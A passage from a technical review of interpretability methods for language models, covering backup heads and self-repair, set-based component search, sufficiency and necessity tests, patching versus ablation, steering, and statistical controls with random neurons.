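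Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the name task by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads, known as backup name movers, compensated for most of the loss. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Some of the apparent repair comes from heads that stop lowering the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers it by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. Normalisation can also contribute. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one contribution can make the others larger even if no component acts as a backup.

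Self-repair sets a limit on every ranking that looks only at the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Better estimates of single effects cannot tell the two apart. Their remedy is to remove the components already selected, S, and measure every remaining component u again:

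Score of u = size of u's effect after removing S − size of u's effect in the intact model

A backup component scores high because its effect appears only after the removal. A component scores 0 if it is irrelevant in both conditions or matters equally in both. The score combines all of u's interactions with S and doesn't measure them individually. Computing it takes two forward passes per candidate.

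In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Two passes per candidate would be too many for hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a gradient version did almost as well, at 93.8%. It compares attribution scores computed once in the intact model and once after the removal. An experimenter could apply the same procedure to neurons, though they tested it only on heads.

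The list of backups is less certain than these percentages suggest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers with values from the corrupted prompt and found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had almost the same effect as before. Another backup, L10H2, did take over, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues measured effects on the full output distribution, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but the amount of repair may well depend on how the experimenter removes the components.

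Redundancy also explains why patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the effect of patching a component in does not bound the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. A component might therefore produce a recovery that overshoots when patched in, yet seem unnecessary when ablated.

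### Searching over sets of components

The direct solution to these problems is to score sets instead of single components, but the number of sets is far too large to try them all. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed a method called JuntaLearner, published in October 2026, that learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give each component a score that controls how likely it is to enter a set.
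2. Draw several sets of a fixed size, patch each one and measure its joint noising effect.
3. Use gradients to raise the scores of components that contribute to large joint effects.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets.

In GPT-2 small, the sets shrink from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and then 1. Large sets come first because two redundant components show their effect only when both are in the set. Smaller sets then help separate the components that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them. The final ranking is based on the sum of the gradients from the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

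The method can also hold some later components, called "witnesses", at their clean values during the patch so that they cannot compensate. In the rock example, this means holding fixed that Billy's rock misses the bottle, so whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy. On the name task, ordinary noising gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which matches their roles in the intact model.

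Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the effect of patching the circuit as a share of the effect of patching all heads, and "net", which subtracts the average damage to other tasks. The table gives the average circuit recognition score for each:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
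|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (learns to keep the circuit and patch the rest) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching (a gradient estimate) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does only slightly better than patching each head alone. The first row is optimistic because the best settings for each task were picked using the same scores that the table reports. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage over the gradient estimates, which are usually used when exact patching is too slow. Ranking by signed effect also mattered. When exact noising ranked heads by absolute effect instead, heads opposing the answer entered the set early, and its kill score fell from 0.64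 to 0.56.

Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them during training gave better results on all three measures than training on single heads throughout. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only the net score in Qwen3, although witnesses had helped with the name movers. The settings for the second row of the table hold no witnesses fixed in any of the three models.

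The main argument for using JuntaLearner on large models is speed. Exact patching takes one forward pass per component and prompt pair, while JuntaLearner runs a fixed number of training steps regardless of the number of components. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner's slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of the 1,024 heads. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching.

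The difference could be far greater for neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and patching each of them across all positions would take about 30 days at the speed of the head experiment. Each JuntaLearner step would take about as long as it does for heads, but the method would have to learn 448 times as many scores from the same number of sets and might need many more steps. The main experiments used only attention heads, so its performance on neurons is unknown.

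## Testing whether the selected neurons are sufficient and necessary

A large joint effect shows that a set of neurons can change the output, but not whether the set can produce the behaviour without the other neurons (sufficiency) or whether the others can produce it without the set (necessity). Four experiments test for these properties. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sorts them by which prompt the model receives and by whether the experimenter changes the selected set or everything else.

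### The four tests

1. Patch only the set. Run the corrupted prompt, copy in the selected neurons' clean activations, and check whether the behaviour appears.
2. Keep only the set. Run the clean prompt, ablate all the other neurons, and check whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness measures this.
3. Ablate only the set. Run the clean prompt, ablate the selected neurons, and check whether the behaviour disappears. Completeness measures this.
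4. Patch everything except the set. Run the corrupted prompt, copy clean activations into all the other neurons, and check whether the behaviour stays absent. The experimenter has to hold the selected neurons at their corrupted values, because they would otherwise recompute their clean values from the clean activations around them.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
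| Patch only the set | Its clean values are enough to bring back the behaviour | The behaviour also needs clean values elsewhere |
| Keep only the set | The model can do without the neurons that were ablated | The set depends on neurons it leaves out |
| Ablate only the set | The rest of the model cannot replace the set | Other neurons duplicate its work or take over, or the model does not use it |
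| Patch everything except the set | No other route carries enough information | Another route is enough by itself |

Patching the set and keeping the set both test sufficiency, but patching is easier to pass. A patched neuron receives its clean value from the experimenter, whereas a kept neuron has to compute its value from whatever still reaches it. A small example shows how the results can differ. Let s be the selected neuron and r the only other neuron. Both normally have the value 0 on the corrupted prompt, ablation sets a neuron to 0, and an output of 1 means that the behaviour is present:

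| How the model works | Patch only s | Keep only s | Ablate only s | Patch everything except s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only s affects the output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either s or r is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The output needs both s and r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r feeds s, and s feeds the output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r is silent unless s is missing from the clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the model in the top row passes every test. Patching s, without the other tests, would give the same result in four of the five models. The bottom row is a case of self-repair. Ablating s activates r, so the behaviour persists, but patching everything except s keeps r at its usual value of 0, and the behaviour stays absent.

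### Arithmetic neurons shared by symbols, text and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran three of these tests on neurons that Llama models use for arithmetic. They posed the same calculations as symbolic expressions, word problems and Python code to find out whether the same neurons handle all three. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, which represents every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so it predicts each answer in one step.

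For each operation and format, they ranked neurons on 100 prompts that the model answers correctly and kept another 100 for testing. They used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then exact patching to re-rank them. The shared set contains the neurons in the top k for all three formats. The overlap between the three lists, as a share of all the neurons on them, was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, so the neurons further down each list are more specific to one format.

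In the keep-only test, Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of the unselected neurons with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when about 100 to 500 of the 14,336 neurons per layer were kept. It rose more gradually for multiplication and division. Random sets of the same size did worse for every operation and format. In the ablate-only test, which they call a knockout, removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

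These results apply only to the MLP blocks in the later half of the model. In the keep-only test, every attention head in the model and every MLP neuron in layers 0 to 15 stayed active. Attention brings the numbers in the question to the final token, and the earlier layers may do part of the calculation. This is like testing whether s depends on r in the table above without ever ablating r. The experiment therefore shows that a small share of the late neurons is enough when the rest of the model supplies their usual inputs, but not that these neurons can do arithmetic by themselves.

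The parts of the model left intact also raise the faithfulness score, because the baseline ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, whereas the test ablates only late MLP neurons. In a hypothetical example, the outcome measure is 1.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated, and 0.6 with only the late MLP neurons ablated. An empty set of neurons would then have a faithfulness of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2) = 0.5. Random sets get the same increase, so the gap between the scores of the shared neurons and the random ones is more informative than the shared neurons' score alone.

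The outcome measure is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit. It equals 1 when the model answers correctly, but it can also be close to 1 when the model is wrong. If the correct answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong one has 20, the measure is 0.9, although the model gives the wrong answer about seven times the probability. A faithfulness close to 1 therefore does not guarantee that the model still gets most of the sums right.

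Naganna and colleagues also patched only the shared neurons, using calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied these neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Patching about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of multiplication errors. It corrected about 90% of division errors when the activations came from word problems. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost no errors.

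They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. The patch is weak evidence for that conclusion. In most cases, a linear probe could read the answer at the final token from layer 19 onwards, so many of the copied activations come from layers where the model has already computed the answer. Copying them could correct the output even if the failing format normally relied on other neurons.

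### A set that fails the ablation test

Neurons with high attribution scores can turn out to be unnecessary. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected neurons for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A neuron entered a task's set if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They then zeroed the set and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size:

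Necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the selected set) / accuracy of the intact model

If accuracy falls from 100% to 90% without the random neurons and to 30% without the selected ones, necessity is 0.6. Necessity was clearly positive for addition and for three sets of multiple-choice questions, but zeroing the selected neurons did not change accuracy on the name task.

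One likely reason is that attention heads perform much of the computation for this task. The logit difference may also have dropped without lowering accuracy, since the intact models answered every prompt correctly. The selection threshold also matters. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to recur on 85% of the prompts instead of half, the sets became much smaller and necessity fell from about 51 percentage points to between 5 and 19.

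### Detecting AI-written text with frozen BERT

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) found that patching their selected neurons changed far more decisions than patching random ones. Ablating the selected neurons made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with the patching result.

BERT is a transformer that reads a whole text at once. It places a special token at the start, and researchers often use that token's vector to represent the text. Blicharz and Grunwald took this vector from each of BERT's 12 layers, without training the model further, which gave 9,216 coordinates per text. Their "neurons" are these residual-stream coordinates, not hidden MLP activations. They studied six text generators separately, with 3,750 human and 3,750 AI-written texts for each.

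To select coordinates, they trained a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and kept the coordinates with nonzero weights. They repeated this on 15 splits of the data. Depending on the generator, 45 to 62 coordinates were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 12 of the 15 selections. The interventions used the full selection from each split, which had 53 to 92 coordinates. A separate probe used all 9,216 coordinates to classify the text as human or AI-written.

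For the patching test, they copied the selected coordinates from an AI-written text into a human text on a similar subject, and counted how often the probe changed its decision to "AI". For the ablation test, they replaced the same coordinates with their averages:

| Generator | Decisions changed by patching the selected set | Decisions changed by patching a random set | Accuracy lost by ablating the selected set (percentage points) |
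|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 |

Patching the selected coordinates from AI-written into human-written texts changed 10 to 16 times as many of the probe's decisions as patching random coordinates. Patching them from human-written into AI-written texts changed 0.65% to 5.74% of decisions, 7 to 12 times as many as patching random coordinates. Blicharz and Grunwald therefore call the selected set sufficient to drive the probe's "AI" decisions and partially necessary to preserve them.

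"Sufficient" is too strong for a patch that leaves at least 91% of decisions unchanged. The ratio shows that the selection is much better than chance, but the percentage of decisions changed shows how often the set can determine the decision. Blicharz and Grunwald reply that low percentages are expected because the patch changes fewer than 1% of the coordinates the probe reads. This is a fair explanation, but it also means the remaining coordinates usually outweigh the selected ones.

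Counting changed decisions also misses partial effects. Suppose the probe gives a human text a score of −4 and an AI-written text a score of +4, and the sign determines the decision. A patch that raises the human text's score from −4 to −1 covers 3/8 of the difference between the two scores, but it counts as having no effect because the sign stays the same. The average change in score would have measured how much of the difference passes through the selected coordinates.

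A new probe trained on the stable coordinates alone reached an accuracy of 86.5% to 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the probe trained on all coordinates. The stable coordinates therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the texts apart. The ablation results indicate that the remaining coordinates contain it too, except perhaps for Cohere, where ablating the stable coordinates did clearly more damage than ablating random sets (0.06 points).

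The experiment changed stored activations and passed them to the probe without running BERT on the changed values, so the results do not describe BERT's own behaviour. In a forward pass, changing a coordinate in layer 3 would also change layers 4 to 12, but here those layers kept their old values. The probe adds up weighted coordinates, so the patched coordinates could not interact and no later component could compensate. The study therefore measures how one classifier spreads its weights over coordinates that largely repeat the same information.

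### Why patching and ablation disagree

The two interventions replace an activation with different values, so they measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for a model in which every component adds its own contribution to the output. Applied to neurons, let the model's score be

Score = c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n

where a₁ to a_n are the neurons' activations, w₁ to w_n are fixed weights, and c is everything else. The model gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Then:

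Effect of patching neuron i = w_i × (a_i on the source prompt − a_i on the base prompt)

Effect of zeroing neuron i = −w_i × (a_i on the base prompt)

The effect of patching a neuron depends on the difference between its activations on the two prompts, while the effect of zeroing it depends only on its activation on the base prompt, so neither effect limits the size of the other. If a neuron's activation is 5 on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but zeroing it changes the score by 5 times its weight. If its activation is 0 on the base prompt and 5 on the source prompt, patching it changes the score by 5 times its weight, and zeroing it has no effect.

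Redundancy can make the disagreement complete. The paper constructs a case in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one component does not. Here is a version with three neurons. Each has a weight of 1 and an activation of −0.4 on the base prompt and 1 on the source prompt, and c is 0.2:

| Change to the base run | Activations | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | −1.0 | B |
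| Patch one neuron | 1, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.4 | A |
| Zero one neuron | 0, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.6 | B |
| Zero two neurons | 0, 0, −0.4 | −0.2 | B |
| Zero all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | A |

The three neurons together hold the score below zero. Patching any one of them changes the answer, but zeroing any one does not. Zeroing a neuron removes only its own support for answer B, whereas patching it also adds support for answer A. No other component in this model adjusts when a neuron is zeroed, so a neuron can seem unnecessary even without self-repair. Zeroing all three together shows that the set is necessary.

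Mean ablation follows the same rule, with the average activation in place of zero. This helps to explain the BERT results. Half of the texts were written by humans and half by AI, so the overall average lies midway between the two class averages. Replacing an AI-written text's coordinates with the overall average therefore moves the probe's score towards "human" only half as far, on average, as copying them from a human text. As a result, mean ablation will change fewer decisions, even if both methods act on the same information.

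The paper also reports the disagreement in a small trained transformer. Each prompt lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a token. The marker indicates whether the token is the key to look up or a coded form of the key that the network has to decode first. Patching the output of the first MLP block from one format into the other changed the answer in 85% of cases, and the median patch produced 1.043 times the full difference between the formats. Yet after ablation removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the network still answered 57% of the prompts in the affected format correctly. In nearly all the other cases, it used the coded token as the key, so the ablation had removed the decoding step and left the lookup intact.

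Ablating a larger set does not always do more damage to the behaviour. In another of these networks, removing part of one attention head made the network wrongly decode plain keys on 93% of the prompts in the plain format. Also removing part of the MLP block in the same layer restored the accuracy on plain keys to 99.7%, but the network then treated 97.7% of the coded keys as plain. An experimenter who tested only plain keys would conclude that the head is necessary but that the head and the MLP block together are not. Ablation tests should therefore cover both the plain and the coded prompt of each pair.

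The formulas are exact only if the components' effects add up without interacting. In five small networks trained on the task with coded keys, the additive model predicted the results of 39 ablations less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off between small and harmful interactions that initially looked clear in 14 of these ablations did not hold for the other 25. For neurons in a large model, the formulas explain why the two tests can disagree, but they cannot predict the exact results.

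### Graded steering

Patching and ablation each compare two settings of a neuron. Steering varies its activation in steps, which shows how large a change is needed to alter the answer:

new activation = α × original activation

An α of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 is the same as zero ablation, and 2 doubles the activation. Suppose the logit for a capital city is 2 higher than the logit for its state, and one neuron contributes 3 to this difference. If the contributions from the rest of the model stay the same, the difference becomes 2 − 3(1 − α), and the answer changes when α falls below 1/3. If the neuron contributed only 1, lowering α from 1 to 0 would reduce the difference from 2 to 1 without changing the answer.

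Arora and colleagues steered a single neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The neuron is part of their circuit for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They labelled its group "say a capital" because the automatically generated descriptions of the neurons in it all mention capitals. On 50 questions of the same kind, they varied α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital (e.g. Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas).

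Steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, not just the one about Dallas. This is a strong result for one neuron out of 458,752. When the answer changes from Austin to Texas, the model has still worked out which state Dallas is in, which indicates that the neuron matters for choosing to name that state's capital. The neuron is not sufficient for the whole task, since other neurons have to identify the state and its capital.

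Arora and colleagues also steered six groups of neurons on the Dallas question. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which fits the group's label. Steering changed the top answer for every group except the one labelled "state". These results are weaker evidence than the test on 50 questions, because the researchers chose a separate α for each group from a range of −4 to 4 and showed the effect on only one prompt. A value of −4 reverses the sign of an activation and makes it four times as large, which may never happen in normal use. A change that appears when α is near 1 is better evidence about how the model normally works than one that appears only at the extremes.

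### How the choice of ablation changes faithfulness

The replacement value is only one of the choices that affect a faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known patching studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the attention-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. The original study had reported that the circuit preserves 87% of the full model's logit difference. Small changes to the test raised or lowered this figure:

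| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections between components instead of whole components | higher |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only at specified positions | lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of the logit differences | higher |

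Some combinations scored above 100% or below 0%. The median was well above 100% for the version that best matches the original hypothesis, which specifies both the connections and their token positions.

The last row of the table concerns only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages gives (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. A prompt on which the full model is almost undecided can dominate the second average. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

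Later studies also found that conclusions can depend on the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs appeared to work slightly better on that group than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other inputs, but in none when they were replaced with averages, and it vanished when they were replaced with zeros. The choice between ablating whole components and ablating individual connections mattered even more. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole components outside the circuit preserved 35–90% of the accuracy, while zeroing every connection outside it preserved at most 0.5%. Keeping a whole component also keeps its connections to parts of the model outside the circuit, which makes the test much easier to pass.

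A high keep-only score can also be misleading by itself. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares sets of attention heads in Llama models. On several languages, one comparison set preserved more accuracy than the proposed circuit when all the other heads were set to zero. But zeroing the comparison set itself did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. Other heads may have been able to do the same work as the comparison set, or some may have interfered with the answer until they were zeroed.

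The choice of ablation method affects rankings as well as final scores. Gong and colleagues tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60.3% of the time with zero ablation and 75.3% with mean ablation. Their own method, which measures each head again after removing the main ones, gave more stable rankings, with the same figure between 94.1% and 97.4% across four replacement methods.

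The evidence for single neurons is more reassuring. Li and Subramani repeated their ablations with averages instead of zeros, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98 across tasks and selection thresholds. One likely reason is that they ablated only the selected neurons, which are a small part of the model. A keep-only test replaces far more neurons, so a poor replacement value can do more damage. A high correlation means only that the two methods order the results similarly, so the sizes of the losses may still differ.

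No single replacement value is right for every question, because each removes different information. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant. Setting it to zero makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct, because only setting the value to zero removes the position information.

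The same choice arises with language models. On the name task, zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit must include the parts that work this out. Mean ablation over similar prompts tests only how the model chooses between the names. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching, which preserves everything the two prompts share. The study found that performance was much harder still to preserve when the ablated parts took their activations from random texts. It therefore used mean ablation, and also checked that ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance.

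## Comparing the selected neurons with random neurons, other inputs and other tasks

Ablating a set of neurons can damage a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study. The set may simply be large, it may contain unusually active neurons, or it may supply a signal that the model needs for every question. Each of the following comparisons can rule out one such explanation:

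| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random neurons, same number | Losing that many neurons always does this much damage |
| Random neurons from the same layers and modules | Neurons in those places matter more in general |
| Neurons with similar activations or weights | Any equally large change would have the same effect |
| The same neurons with values from other inputs | The neurons supply a signal that is the same for every input |
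| The same neurons on other tasks | The model needs these neurons for everything it does |
| The same analysis of an untrained model | The method finds such neurons in any network |

### Random neurons

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses this control for 5,228 neurons associated with parts of speech, about 1.1% of the model's 458,752 neurons. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for equally many random neurons, so the number of disabled neurons explains little of the effect.

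The study drew its random neurons layer by layer, so that each layer lost the same number of neurons in both conditions. A neuron in layer 2 can influence every later layer, while a neuron in the last layer can only influence the output directly. If the selected neurons are mostly in early layers and the random ones are not, the comparison partly measures the difference between layers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also matches its random neurons by layer when it zeroes 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that have counterparts in GPT-2, and it repeats the random draw five times.

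Comparison with random neurons is a weak test, because most neurons have hardly any effect on a given behaviour and almost any sensible selection will do better. The selected coordinates in the BERT study did better than random ones, although patching them changed few decisions.

### Matching modules, weights and activations

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls when searching for "keystone neurons", which a model needs for everything. They count each row or column of the attention and MLP projection matrices as a neuron, which gives about 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded activations on four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, code and a question in another language) and ranked the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then zeroed more and more of the top neurons until the model collapsed. This took 90 neurons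 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,077 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of their four benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and Math500 (mathematics). Every control removes as many neurons as the keystone set has:

| Neurons zeroed | Llama, MMLU | Llama, Math500 | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
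| Random neurons | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
| Random neurons from the attention keys | 70.2 | 48.2 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Neurons with a large weight norm | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |

The weight norm is the length of a neuron's weight vector, so it limits how strongly the neuron can respond or write. Matching it made a large difference in Qwen. Random neurons barely affected the model, but neurons with similarly large weights lowered its Math500 score from 74.8% to 10.8%. Large weights account for much of the damage in Qwen, but not for the complete collapse. In Llama, Ji and colleagues had to zero about 144,000 random neurons, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set, before all four benchmark scores reached zero.

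Ji and colleagues selected the keystone neurons for their high activation, but none of these controls matches them on activation. Zeroing a neuron removes all of its current activation, so zeroing a very active neuron is a bigger intervention than zeroing a typical one. Ji and colleagues conclude that the keystone neurons are not just an arbitrary group of highly active neurons. Testing this would require another group of about equally active neurons, which may be hard to find because the keystone neurons are the most active ones.

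*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that are specific to one language and replaces their activations with their average on other languages. To match the size of the change, it expresses each shift in standard deviations of the neuron's activation and shifts random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons did about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected ones. It also harmed the target language and the other languages equally (0.013 on the study's damage measure), whereas shifting the selected neurons harmed the target language much more than the others (0.006).

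Even this match is incomplete, because two neurons can move by the same number of standard deviations and still change the residual stream by very different amounts. If one neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 0.01 and another's has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of three standard deviations is 0.03 for the first and 3 for the second. What a neuron adds to the residual stream is its activation times its output vector, so a stricter control would match

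Size of the change = |change in activation| × length of the output vector

This accounts for both activation and output weight norm. If changing the selected neurons still does far more damage than changing the controls, the difference must come from the direction of the change, since the size is the same.

### From random draws to a p-value

Many studies draw only one or a few random sets. One draw is weak evidence because the effects of random sets can vary widely. Suppose 1% of a model's neurons have a large effect on the answer and the rest have none. The probability that a random set of 12 neurons contains at least one important neuron is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. A single random set will therefore probably have no effect, which makes a selected set with one important neuron look special, although about one random set in nine would do as well.

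When Ji and colleagues zeroed 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, the MMLU score did not change, but the Math500 score fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. They do not report the spread across random draws, so a reader cannot tell whether zeroing 126 random neurons usually lowers the score this much or whether this draw happened to include important neurons.

With many draws, the experimenter can report a percentile, the share of random sets whose effect is smaller than the selected set's. She can also compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the selected set were just another random draw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula for comparisons with randomised networks, and it works equally well for random sets:

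p = (1 + number of random draws with an effect at least as large) / (number of draws + 1)

If 2 of 99 random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The 1 in the numerator counts the selected set itself, so p can never be zero. The number of draws limits how small it can be:

| Random draws | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
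| 100 | 0.0099 |

At least 19 random draws are needed to reach the customary significance threshold of 0.05. Fewer draws can still be persuasive if the random effects lie close together and the selected effect is a hundred times larger, but the reader then has to assume that more draws would not have produced a few very large effects.

The p-value is valid only if the comparison uses prompts that played no part in selecting the neurons.

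Testing a whole set is also much easier than testing every neuron. At a threshold of 0.05, about 23,000 of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons would pass by chance if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000001. Getting a p-value that small with the formula above would take about 9.2 million random draws.

### Formal tests of a circuit

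Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned comparisons of this kind into a set of statistical tests. They tested circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, but the logic also applies to neurons. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60% in their experiments) and lower on the rest.
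- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should reveal nothing about the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the experimenters add random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs, whose correct form is known, and to four that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers:

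| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable) | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

All three tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against that assumption. A circuit is therefore more likely to pass when it is tested with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit passes.

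Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test asks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and used a binomial test at the 0.05 level. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass, because if it were more faithful than exactly 90% of all random circuits, it would beat 96 or more with a probability of 0.024 and 95 or more with a probability of 0.058. The circuits for the name task and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits even when those contained 90% of the model's connections. The other two circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the connections.

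The partial necessity test similarly checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random connections came only from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. A necessity claim should therefore state where the random sets came from. This choice matters less for neurons if the selected set is a tiny fraction of the model, because random sets will rarely include any of the selected neurons.

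For the name task and greater-than, replacing the activations on the circuit's connections with corrupted values did more damage than replacing those on every connection in the model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not a reliable measure of a circuit's quality. On the name task, the extra damage is probably due to the overshoot that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they corrupted only the circuit's heads.

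### The same neurons with values from other inputs

A set of neurons can affect a model's output much more than random neurons do and still carry no information about the question. Yavuz found such a set in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the correct letter and the other one, which he calls the margin. He zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21 one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. He selected 12 neurons, the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient estimate.

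These neurons passed all the usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 neurons | margin falls by 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons from the same layers | no change |
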